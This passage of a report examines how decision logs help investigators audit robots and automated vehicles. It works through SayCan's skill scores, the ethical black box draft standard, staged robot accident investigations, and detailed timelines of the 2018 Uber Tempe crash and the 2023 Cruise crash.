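|---|---|---|---|
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 |
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| Put down the sponge | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.040 |
| Done | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.006 |

If the robot chose skills by usefulness alone, it would reach for a sponge on the other side of the room. Because it also uses the success score, it drives to the sponge first.

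A log of this table is a good decision record. Both scores are learned judgments, at least in principle, and the decision layer is one multiplication and a comparison, which an auditor can replay with a calculator. The auditor can also work out how close the decision was, which the transcript of an agent that picks its own tools doesn't show. "Pick up the sponge" would have won only with a success score above 0.285 ÷ 0.50 = 0.57, so a small error in that score can't explain the choice.

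### Where the success scores come from

In the table above, only the success score for "pick up the sponge" comes from a trained model. Ahn and colleagues set the others by formula:

- **Picking up.** The program takes the trained model's raw value *v* and rescales it as (*v* − 0.2) ÷ 0.3, limited to the range from 0 to 1. A raw value of 0.23 becomes 0.10.
- **Finding or going to something.** The score depends on distance and reaches 0 only at 100 metres. In a kitchen ten metres across, it is always at least 0.90.
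- **Putting down.** The score is always 1.0, even if the gripper is empty. The researchers found that PaLM could be relied on to put things down only after picking them up.
- **Done.** The score is always 0.1, so that the robot stops if nothing else is feasible.

These shortcuts are reasonable, but an auditor would be wrong to read every number in the column as a measured chance of success. The fixed success score of 0.1 for "done" can also determine what the robot does. Suppose a person asks for two sodas, and after the first delivery PaLM rates "done" at 0.90 and "find a Pepsi" at 0.08. If finding the Pepsi has a success score of 0.95, the products are 0.090 and 0.076, so the robot stops after one soda. PaLM made the larger mistake, but the robot would have continued if the constant had been 0.08 instead of 0.1. As with the £500 limit in the refund rule, the auditor needs to know which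 constants were in use that day and who chose them.

The score for picking up an object comes from a controller that learned by trial and error in simulation. A different controller, trained to imitate human operators, moved the arm because it succeeded more often. The log therefore records the first controller's estimated chance of success, even though the second made the movements.

### The kitchen trial

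Ahn and colleagues gave the robot 101 requests involving 15 objects and five locations. Some were direct ("let go of the coke can") and others needed many steps. Three people judged whether each plan could fulfil the request, and three watched the robot carry it out and judged whether it succeeded. A plan or attempt counted as a success if at least two of the three people said it was.

| | Mock kitchen | Real kitchen |
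|---|---|---|
| Correct plan | 84% | 81% |
| Request fulfilled | 74% | 60% |

The success scores helped. Without them, the robot chose skills by usefulness alone and produced a correct plan for 67% of requests. On the 11 requests that depended most on where the robot was and what it was holding, removing the scores lowered the rate from 64% to 18%.

The researchers attributed 65% of the planning errors to PaLM and 35% to the success scores. These percentages are rough because only about 16 plans failed in the mock kitchen. On long requests, PaLM's most common error was stopping too early, after bringing one object of two. It also had trouble with negation, as in "bring me a snack that isn't an apple".

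Logging the two scores separately makes this division possible. Someone who knows which skill the robot should have chosen can see which score kept it from being chosen. The log doesn't show why PaLM rated "done" so highly, or why the other model misjudged the robot's chances of grasping a can.

In the real kitchen, planning failed on 19% of requests, and on another 21% the robot failed to carry out a correct plan. So in slightly more than half of the failures, every recorded choice was correct. In a separate test with drawers, all 21 plans were correct, but the robot fulfilled only 33% of the requests, mostly because it didn't open the drawer wide enough or close it fully.

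### What the list of choices leaves out

SayCan is a modular system, but some of its modules contain an end-to-end model. The record shows a skill such as "pick up the sponge" as a single line. To carry out that skill, a trained controller turns camera images into a series of arm movements, up to 50 in SayCan's tests, with no readable steps in between. If the arm knocks over a glass on the way to the sponge, the auditor can establish little more than that the robot was trying to pick up the sponge.

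The plan is also a list of attempts, because the program adds each chosen skill whether or not it worked. If the gripper misses the sponge, PaLM still receives a history that includes "pick up the sponge", so "bring it to you" is the natural next step. The next round of success scores may reflect the failure, but Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't easily react when a skill fails despite a high score.

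SayCan's researchers made some of the most important choices before the robot moved, when they decided which skills to list. The list had no skill for wiping, so SayCan never scored that option and responded to a spilled drink by bringing a sponge. The researchers also kept drawer opening out of the main trial because the skill wasn't reliable enough. The robot had no skill for asking what a person meant, so an ambiguous request still led to some action. To judge such cases, an auditor needs the history of the list as well as the scores.

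Ahn and colleagues also tried a version in which PaLM first wrote a sentence of explanation. When asked for a fruit-flavoured drink without caffeine, PaLM wrote that it would bring the lime soda, and the robot's plan did so. The program fed the explanation back to PaLM before scoring the skills, so the explanation could affect the choice. An auditor could run an intervention test by changing "lime soda" to "grapefruit soda" in the explanation and recomputing the usefulness scores. Even if the same skill still won, a change in its margin would show that the explanation had some influence, which a test of the final action alone would miss.

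### The ethical black box

SayCan's scores describe the robot's choices, but an accident investigator also needs to know what the robot physically did. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. According to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), a record of the robot's internal ethical reasoning would let an investigator discover "exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision".

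*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) followed with a draft standard for robots designed to interact with people. One record identifies the robot, its maker and the person responsible for it, and the rest describe the robot's operation.

| Content of an operating record | Status |
|---|---|
| Date and time, and the time on the robot's own clock | Required |
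| Size of the record and a checksum | Required |
| Position each motor was told to reach, and the position it reached | Optional |
| Battery level and readings from touch, distance, motion and temperature sensors | Optional |
| Camera stills and sound clips | Optional |
| Commands to the robot and its replies | Optional |
| A four-digit code for the robot's decision, with a reason in words | Optional; the reason can be blank |
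| Fields the manufacturer defines | Optional |

A recorder could therefore comply with the draft without storing any decisions. When the decision field is used, it can be informative. In the draft's sample record, a small wheeled robot turns left with the reason "obstacle detected". Six of its eight infrared sensors read 0.05 and the other two read 0.23 and 0.15, so an investigator can compare the reason with the readings. For SayCan, the code could identify the chosen skill, but the other skills' scores and the version of the language model would have to go into the manufacturer's own fields.

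With the suggested default settings, the recorder stores motor positions and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and camera images every ten seconds. A box that slips from a height of 1.5 metres hits the floor in about 0.55 seconds, so its whole fall can happen between two records.

When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. The draft's example holds 400 records, which would cover about 13 minutes at one record every two seconds. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) gives 17 to 25 hours for aircraft recorders and as little as 30 seconds for those in cars. A crash usually ends a plane's recording, but a household robot may keep driving after its owner has fallen and may overwrite the evidence before anyone arrives. Each record has its own checksum instead of a place in a hash chain, so anyone who edits a record has to recompute only that record's checksum.

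### Three staged investigations

The RoboTIPS project, run by researchers in Bristol and Oxford, tested the recorder in scripted mock accidents. Volunteers played the victim and the witnesses. Investigators who hadn't seen the script then inspected the evidence and interviewed everyone. Because the organisers had written the script, they could check the investigators' conclusions against it.

Winfield (2025) describes the first case, a 2022 pilot with the humanoid robot Pepper as a carer, in *Paris conference on Safe and Ethical AI*, a collection of blog posts. In the scenario, a neighbour finds an elderly man on the floor next to an overturned chair while the robot wanders about. The robot should have called for help when he stopped moving, but apparently hadn't. The investigators combined its log with accounts from the man, the neighbour, a paramedic, a cleaner and the house manager, and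 correctly worked out the robot's role. Winfield calls the testimony "not always reliable" but withholds the findings so that the team could reuse the scenario. It is therefore unclear how much of the investigators' conclusion came from the log.

In the second case, from 2023, a girl becomes so attached to a robot dog that the attachment causes her stress, and a software virus changes the dog's behaviour. For ethical reasons, the team staged only the investigation. RoboTIPS (2025) reports that the investigators used the log and interviews to find the cause of the misbehaviour. The draft standard has no field for a child's attachment to a toy, so they had to learn about that from the interviews.

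*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) gives a full account of the third. Paul, a warehouse worker, wears a powered frame that helps his arms lift boxes. He gets into a scuffle with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul later goes back to work alone, a box hits him in the face, and a colleague finds him unconscious. The frame's recorder stores 12 values a second, including elbow positions, the force at each elbow and readings from muscle sensors, but on the day a fault leaves the muscle readings out of the log.

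Mike said Paul had pushed him on purpose, and Paul denied it. The log showed no movement of the frame's arms at the time, which supported Paul's account, but the muscle readings were missing, so the investigators couldn't be confident. Even a complete log might not have settled the matter, because the frame measures only the elbows and the upper-arm muscles and could miss a shove with the shoulder.

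The investigators were much surer about the second accident. When Paul fell, every value in the log dropped to zero, and they correctly concluded that the frame had lost power, as the organisers had planned. A fault in the recorder could produce the same zeros, as Winfield and colleagues note in their discussion, so their phrase "clear and unambiguous evidence" is too strong. Testimony in the scenario helps to rule out such a fault, because Paul says the frame stopped responding to him and the paramedic finds it too stiff to move his arm. The team recommends logging a regular "heartbeat" entry to confirm that the robot is on and working.

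Only witnesses could explain the rest. Paul had ignored his manager's advice to take a break and had broken company rules by starting without a supervisor. Two of the investigators' four recommendations address workplace conduct. They would keep co-workers at a safe distance and make a manager's order to stop work binding. The other two would prevent the frame from freezing under load and warn the wearer if the muscle sensors fail.

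Afterwards, the investigators wished they had read the log before the interviews so they could have asked better questions. They also thought reading it first was risky, because a log is persuasive but incomplete. A team of two could get the benefits of both orders by having one person interview witnesses before seeing the log.

These exercises support using the recorder as a source of physical evidence. They are weak evidence that it can show exactly why a robot made a wrong decision, which was the hope in 2017. Pepper followed a predefined script, and the exoskeleton failed because someone cut its power, so the investigators did not have to explain a trained model's choice in either case.

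### Robots with a planner and an action model

Many newer robots keep SayCan's division between planning and movement but replace both parts. A reasoning model plans the steps, and a vision-language-action model moves the body. In Google's Gemini Robotics family, for example, the planner, Gemini Robotics-ER, takes in camera images and outputs only text and tool calls. *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* (Byrne and Xia, 2025) explains that it can call an action model, a web search or any function a developer has written.

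The planner and the action model have both improved quickly. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) announced a planner in July 2026 that understands video better and can coordinate several robots. The action model released with it controls the whole body, "from feet to fingertips" (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). A more dexterous successor followed in November (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*).

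The table compares what an auditor could read in a full log of each design.

| Decision point | SayCan | Planner with action model |
|---|---|---|
| Options available | Every skill on the list | The tools are known, but an instruction to the action model can be any sentence |
| Choice of the next step | Two scores and a product for each skill | The chosen call, usually without scores for the alternatives |
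| Reason for the choice | The scores, which arithmetic connects to the action | Written reasoning, which may or may not be faithful |
| Whether the step worked | No separate check | The planner's judgment from video |
| Movement | Not readable inside trained skills | Not readable, though some models write reasoning first |

The newer robots can do far more, but they lack the one calculation that an auditor could replay in the older ones. The planner's call is easy to read ("pick up the sponge"), but the log doesn't show how close the planner came to choosing something else. In this respect, the robot is a physical version of the single-loop agent from the start of the report. A company can restore part of the decision layer by putting a rule engine between the planner and its tools. For example, the engine could block and log any call to the action model while a person is within reach of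 the arm. But it would depend on a learned judgment about where the person is, and it couldn't inspect the arm's path once the movement had begun.

The planner improves on SayCan because it can check whether each step worked. For example, it can judge from the video whether the robot is holding the sponge, and try again if it isn't. This is another learned judgment, so the log should contain it along with the images behind it. Instrument readings are learned judgments too, and should be logged in the same way. Google DeepMind (2026) released a planner in April that can read the needle on a pressure gauge. If a written rule closes a valve when the pressure exceeds 4 bar and the planner reads 3.8, an auditor can replay the rule and compare the reading with the stored image.

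The action model may also give its own explanation. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a version that writes out its reasoning in ordinary language before the robot moves. This makes the robot's behavior easier to understand. Researchers working on driving have studied more closely whether such reasoning also affects movement.

A planner that runs in a data centre also splits the evidence between two computers. An investigator has to know how far apart the computers' clocks were to match a call with the movement that followed. The ethical black box draft specifies storing the robot's time next to the recorder's, which addresses a small version of this problem. The investigator should also check whether the planner's maker allowed its use for the job the robot was doing. Google DeepMind (2026) prohibits the use of its July planner in safety-critical applications in the model card.

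## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, required someone to explain a trained model's output, which the staged robot accidents never did. At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk. She died at the scene. The car was a Volvo XC90 with an experimental driving system. An Uber employee, the operator, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

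The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States without assigning blame. According to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019), the Tempe case was the agency's first investigation of a fatal crash involving a self-driving test car. Uber's system was modular and logged values at each stage. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* and final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), include enough of those values to follow the car's decisions almost step by step.

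### From sensors to brakes

The car had radars, cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software turned their readings into movement in four steps:

1. It gave each object a label: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", which meant unknown.
2. It assumed a goal that was typical for the label. For example, it expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to keep following the lane.
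3. It predicted the object's path from the goal and from the object's earlier positions, known as its tracking history.
4. If that path crossed the car's own, it changed the car's speed or steering.

The label is the learned judgment, and written rules determined much of what followed from it. Three of them mattered in Tempe.

The first concerned tracking history. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It could therefore treat a person who had been walking steadily for three seconds as a newly detected object.

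Under the second rule, the software assigned no goal to an object labelled "other". It treated the object as static and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could predict that they would cross if it kept labelling them as pedestrians and could measure their speed.

The third rule covered emergencies, which Uber defined as situations where avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration changes) above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software began *action suppression*, in which it withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard again and looked for another path. The operator could also take over during that second. If the danger remained and braking within the limits could still prevent the crash, the car braked. Otherwise it sounded an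 alert and slowed gradually, without braking hard to make the crash less severe.

Uber introduced the delay out of a reasonable concern that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. Other drivers had rear-ended its test cars 25 times in the previous 18 months, though the NTSB doesn't link those crashes to false alarms. But the rule relied on an attentive operator, and the software gave no alert when the one-second delay began.

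### The last 5.6 seconds

The table combines the NTSB's timeline with the rule that applied at each point. The car was in the right-hand through lane, and Herzberg was crossing from its left.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Rule applied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | First detection, so no history | No predicted path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | "Other" has no goal, and lidar has no history for the object | Static, outside the car's lane |
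| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Label changed, so history dropped | Static, outside the car's lane |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Label kept, so goal and history both count | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating several times | History dropped at each change | Static or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Label changed, so history dropped | Static, outside the car's lane |
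| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Label kept, so goal and history both count | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | No goal and no history | Static, partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Label changed, but the object gets a goal; emergency limits exceeded | In the car's lane; action suppression begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression over; braking within the limits can't prevent the crash | Alert sounds; plan to slow gradually |

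For about four seconds, the software had Herzberg's position but predicted that she would either stay put or travel along the next lane, parallel to the car. Neither prediction put her in front of the car. At 1.5 seconds before impact, she was partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to pass to her right. But she was walking to the right, and 0.3 seconds later the car could no longer pass her on that side.

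The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The car was slowing for a right turn at the next junction when it lost about 4 mph between 2.5 and 0.2 seconds before impact. It had made that plan 3.6 seconds before impact. An auditor needs the log of plans as well as the speed column, because the speeds alone could suggest that the car was reacting to Herzberg.

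### Testing the rules with the recorded figures

The log doesn't just show that the rules contributed to the crash. It also allows rough estimates of how much each one mattered.

Herzberg's positions were enough to predict the collision without a correct label. She was about 3 metres from the central median 5.6 seconds before impact, and about 6 metres from it 3.9 seconds before impact, when she entered the next lane. At that speed, roughly 1.8 metres per second, a straight path would put her about 13 metres from the median when the car arrived, and the car's lane ran from about 10 to 14 metres. The software had this information when the car was still 74 metres away and could have stopped by braking at less than 3 m/s², but the reset rule kept discarding it.

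The emergency rule is also simple to check from the recorded speeds, which put the car about 22 metres from the point of impact 1.2 seconds before the collision. Stopping in that distance from 43 mph requires braking at about 8.4 m/s², which is over the limit of 7 m/s², so the rule required suppression. One second later, the car was less than 4 metres from the point of impact, too close for any car to stop at that speed.

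Removing the delay alone would have achieved little. If the software had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, as hard as its limits allowed, the impact speed would still have been roughly 30 to 35 mph, because a jerk limit of 5 m/s³ makes the braking build up slowly. Uber later raised that limit to 20 m/s³, which would have cut the impact speed to a little over 20 mph. These estimates ignore any lag in the brakes.

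The published rules don't reproduce every row of the timeline. According to the NTSB automation report, when the software newly labels an object in a traffic lane as a bicycle, it assigns the object the goal of moving with the traffic. That happened at 1.2 seconds but not at 2.6, when the software treated a newly labelled bicycle as static. The final report says only that such an object "could be" given this goal, and both reports warn that path prediction depended on many other factors. The difference didn't affect the outcome, since both predictions kept Herzberg out of the car's lane. But an exact replay would require Uber's code as well as a summary of its rules.

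### Repairs and a rerun

Because the timeline connects each bad prediction to a rule, Uber could make specific fixes. It changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed, and to allow a pedestrian to be assigned the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber also removed action suppression and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash. It reported no increase in false alarms after these changes, but it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence about driving at 45 mph.

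Finding the faulty step in a robot is often harder than fixing it. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), a paper on ranking possible causes of faults in self-driving heavy vehicles, cites a study of 221 robotics bugs in which failures often spread across several components even when the fix was in a single file. In Tempe, the labels, path prediction and emergency braking all contributed to the crash, and the reset rule could not be seen from the car's behaviour.

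The NTSB asked Uber what difference the changes would have made, so Uber ran a September 2018 version of its software on the sensor data from the crash. Uber reported that this version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, when she was about 88 metres away. The software then predicted that she would cross the car's path, and it would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact.

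Unlike the replay of a refund decision, Uber's rerun recomputed the judgment from the raw sensor data with a different model. Such a rerun is possible only if the company has kept that data, which takes up far more space than a list of labels.

Developers routinely use such reruns. *Industry Best Practices in Robotics Software Engineering* (2022) describes how Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, tests new software on millions of miles of logged driving. In an *open-loop* test, the software receives recorded data and engineers look at its response at a single moment. In a *closed-loop* test, the simulation starts from a moment in the log and then generates new data as the car moves.

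An open-loop test becomes unreliable once the new software does something different from the recorded car. If the software brakes, the images still come from a car that didn't brake. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) suggests that this approach suits questions about roughly the first second after a change, before other road users have time to respond. A closed-loop test can supply images from the car's new position, but the other road users may follow their recorded paths without reacting to the car, as they do in *DriveE2E* (2025).

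These limits matter less in Tempe than they might elsewhere. The important question is whether the new software would have recognised Herzberg and decided to brake, and both steps would have come before the car's movement changed much. The car then had ample room to stop with ordinary braking.

A bigger uncertainty is which kind of simulation Uber ran. The automation report describes a simulation of the recorded sensor data, but the NTSB final report describes a simulation of the circumstances, with the surroundings and Herzberg's known positions. If Uber rebuilt the scene, the correct label is weaker evidence, because a simulated pedestrian may be easier to recognise than a real one at night. In the driving simulator *ReCast* (unrelated to the work of the same name on errors in agent logs), the same driving software produced different results depending on how the simulator drew the other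 vehicles.

In the rerun, the new software also labelled Herzberg correctly, so the result doesn't show whether the repaired rules would have worked with the old labels. An intervention test could have checked this by feeding the recorded sequence of labels into the repaired rules. The estimate from her positions suggests that the repaired rules would have worked, but the actual software might have given more weight to the assumed goal of a vehicle or bicycle.

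Volvo ran a separate simulation of its own automatic braking system, which Uber had switched off because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. The system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. Thatcham Research, a British research organisation, then tested a real car of the same model with a moving dummy and a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

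### What the log left unexplained

The log records that the software labelled Herzberg a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but not why. The published timeline has no scores for the rejected labels, so nobody outside Uber can tell whether "pedestrian" was almost chosen or was never likely. The labels also may not have come from a trained model alone. The software combined data from three kinds of sensor, giving priority to some sensors and to more recent observations, and a change in priority might have changed a label.

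Some accounts blamed the software's failure to classify the victim as a pedestrian on a rule that didn't exist. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the software couldn't label anyone a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. The NTSB's wording could be read this way, since the agency wrote that the system never classified her as a pedestrian "because" she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. But its final report explains that the software could identify pedestrians anywhere and only lacked the ability to assign them a goal of crossing when they were away from a crosswalk. The distinction affects the repair, because a missing rule can be added quickly, while a model that fails to recognise a person with a bicycle at night may need new training data.

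The software planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact, but because of a communication delay, the log also doesn't show whether the slowdown began before the operator took over. The answer wouldn't change what happened to Herzberg, but the same gap could determine the outcome of a case where responsibility depended on whether the software or the driver controlled a few metres of braking.

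The NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, published two months after the crash, already listed the labels "unknown object", "vehicle" and "bicycle". It stated that the system determined 1.3 seconds before impact that emergency braking was needed. According to Uber, emergency braking was disabled while the computer was driving, and the system was not designed to alert the operator. The report did not yet mention the loss of tracking history or the one-second delay. Anyone who relied on it would have blamed the disabled braking and missed the rule that reset the tracking history.

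Investigators also depended on Uber for the data. The company gave them a summary of events and, at their request, a playback of the sensor and vehicle data, which they used to build the timeline. The group that examined the automation had three members, one each from the NTSB, Uber and Volvo.

Volvo's built-in modules recorded the car's movements separately from Uber's system, and the NTSB confirmed that the two sets of data matched. Video also showed Herzberg for about the last two seconds. Only Uber's system recorded the labels and predicted paths. Nothing in the reports suggests that anyone altered them, but to confirm this, an auditor would want a copy of a hash-chain code kept outside Uber. A later section covers what the law requires a car to record.

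### A crash in which the software broke no rule

The driving system reported no sensor or software failures on the trip, and the NTSB describes its response in the final seconds as following its design. An audit that looked only for violations of the software's rules would have found none. The fault lay in the rules and in the labels they acted on. (A wrong label also triggered the wrong response in the Cruise crash of 2023, which the next section covers.)

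The rule for unknown objects was the easiest to criticise. Courthouse News quoted the law professor Bryant Walker Smith, who argued that a car that doesn't know what is in front of it should "absolutely" slow down. Uber could have made the car slow only for unknown objects in a traffic lane, since slowing for every one, including those beside the road, could make it stop constantly. Herzberg was in a traffic lane for almost four seconds.

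Uber also knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks. Its operators met such pedestrians while testing, and its cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Uber trained its operators with motorised dummies that crossed this way, but its software had no goal for pedestrians who did so. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed this foreseeable risk.

The operator told investigators that she had been using the tablet that displayed the driving system's status and that her personal phone was in her purse, but other logs contradicted her account. The tablet had recorded no input in the last 19 minutes before the crash. Records from a streaming service showed that her account had been playing a television programme throughout the trip, and video showed her looking down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have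 had two to four seconds to start responding in time.

The official probable cause begins with her. It was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone was distracting her. The NTSB then lists three failings at Uber that contributed:

- inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks
- ineffective oversight of operators
- a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails

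It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona did not oversee testing sufficiently.

That statement covers the label changes and the reset rule under risk assessment without naming them, although they are the most precisely documented part of the crash. At the time, Uber's self-driving unit had no safety department, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. It had also reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one about five months earlier. None of this was in the car's log, and investigators found it through interviews and company documents.

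Uber had recordings that could have revealed problems with its operators. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it used video from cameras inside its cars to catch 18 operators breaking its phone policy. But supervisors rarely watched the footage, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed the video of the operator in the crash. According to IEEE Spectrum, Uber also couldn't produce records of when it had carried out phone checks.

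Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with Herzberg's family out of court (Ryan et al., 2024, *What's my role?*). When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it put a second employee back in each car. It also installed a camera that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.

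## The 2023 Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors. As with the label changes in Tempe, the software lost track of the person in front of the car. But the car drove on mainly because of a different error, in which the software misidentified the part of the car that had hit her.

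The woman was crossing Fifth Street against the signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the next one, where a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Nissan's driver fled. The woman survived with serious injuries.

Most public knowledge of the car's software comes from two reports that Cruise paid for and released together (Cruise, 2024). In one, the law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed Cruise's dealings with officials. The other is a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports' timelines and draws safety lessons that neither firm was asked to provide.

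### How the car chose its response

After a collision, the software could stop the car where it was or pull over out of traffic. Exponent describes the choice roughly as follows:

1. The software compared its sensor readings with a threshold to establish whether there had been a collision.
2. It put the object into one of two groups: vehicles and other large objects, or "vulnerable road users", meaning people outside vehicles. Anything it couldn't identify went into the second group.
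3. It estimated whether the impact was on the front, rear, left or right of the car.
4. It used these values and others to estimate the severity, which determined the response.

The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person. It treated a side collision as less severe and would make an "outermost lane stop", moving to the edge of the road. The reason for moving over was that a stationary car can cause further accidents, and Cruise had drawn heavy criticism for cars that blocked traffic.

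The software determined where on the car the impact had occurred by using the object's tracked position just before it. The car's body hid most of the woman from the lidar sensors, which detected only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. It is unclear from the published text how much of the position estimate came from a trained model, but the software applied the rule as if the estimate were correct.

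Losing the "pedestrian" label did not affect this choice, because the rule treated unidentified objects as people. That was a better default than Uber's, which mostly ignored unidentified objects.

A second error contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane when it stopped, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software looked for somewhere else to stop. With a correct map, the car might have stayed where it was, even though the software had misidentified the side of the impact. The decision record should therefore also include the map version.

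### From the last correct label to the final stop

The table starts just before the car hit the woman. Times are in seconds from that impact.

| Time | On the road | In the software |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | The woman is in the car's lane | Last correct "pedestrian" label |
| −0.25 | Car travelling at 19.1 mph | "Occupied space" ahead; commands to brake and steer right |
| 0 | Front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph | Collision detected and recorded as a side impact |
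| 0.23 | Left front wheel runs over her | Anti-lock braking event |
| 1.78 | Car stops | Location not accepted as a place to stop |
| 1.83 | Car moves off with her underneath | Outermost lane stop under way |
| 3.8 | Her body resists the car's motion | Traction control event |
| 5.8 | Car still dragging her | Mismatch between wheel speeds; car enters a "degraded state" and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | Car stops for good, about 20 feet further on | – |

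The car stood still for about 0.05 seconds, too short for anyone to intervene. It reached 7.7 mph while dragging the pedestrian. Exponent says the degraded state caused an "immediate stop", but Koopman points out that the car took another three seconds to stop. That fits a setting that Cruise's definitions describe as slowing gradually.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

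### Two correct actions on a poor picture

The software acted correctly at least twice without knowing what was happening.

The car braked 0.25 seconds before impact because something was in the space ahead. It no longer had a reliable label or track for the woman, but braking was right whatever the object was. It began its final stop 5.8 seconds after impact because the left rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others. Stopping was right, but Cruise's engineers concluded that the software had misdiagnosed the difference as a failed wheel-speed sensor, when the wheel was actually spinning against the woman's leg.

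If the log had held only events and results, it might have read "obstacle ahead, braked" and "wheel fault, stopped", and a reviewer would have marked both as successes. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive at the time, apparently saw the second stop in a similar way. Quinn Emanuel reports that he was said to have remarked at a meeting the next day that it was good the car stopped after 20 feet, because it could have kept going for up to 100 feet or a full block while looking for a place to pull over.

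The initial braking deserves much more credit than the final stop. Braking for any occupied space is a deliberate safeguard against failures of recognition, and it should work again for the next unidentified person. The final stop came from a rule for detecting vehicle faults, which would not protect someone caught between the wheels without slowing any of them. An auditor could check this with an intervention test, by removing the wheel-speed mismatch from the recorded data and simulating the rest of the manoeuvre. If the simulated car keeps going, the real car stopped only because it detected a fault, and the software had no protection against dragging a person.

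The car also braked late. Exponent calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before impact would have kept the car from hitting the woman, but she had only just landed in the lane then, so the software would have had to react instantly. Cruise says the car "unavoidably struck her", and Exponent wrote in its summary that the car might not have avoided her even if it had reacted when the Nissan hit her.

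That last claim is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, when the Cruise car was travelling at 17.6 mph, roughly 23 metres from the point of impact. With ordinary braking of 3 m/s², it could have stopped in about 10 metres. A human driver would probably have needed two to three seconds to react, so Exponent's claim that most people would have hit her too is more plausible. But the software had been tracking both the woman and the Nissan, and 4.8 seconds before impact its predicted paths for them were consistent with a collision. It checked whether either path would cross the car's, but not what would happen if the Nissan hit the woman.

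Koopman points to an earlier decision that would also have looked acceptable in a log of outcomes. While the woman was crossing the Cruise car's lane, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would leave the lane before the car reached her. The prediction was correct. But California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and to slow down or do whatever else is necessary for the pedestrian's safety, and Koopman thinks the car may have broken that law.

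### What the rule did not look at

A decision record for the pull-over might have looked like this: "Object: vulnerable road user. Impact: side. In outermost lane: no. Action: outermost lane stop." Replaying the rule on these values would have confirmed the action. An auditor could have found the mistake only by comparing the recorded values with evidence the rule never used.

A wide-angle camera on the left of the Cruise car showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs while she was under the car, but it neither labelled nor tracked them. The anti-lock brakes and traction control had reacted to her body. Earlier, the software had tracked her as a pedestrian for more than half a minute, until shortly after the Nissan hit her a few feet from the Cruise car. Koopman argues that it shouldn't have been able to "forget"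 someone in that position.

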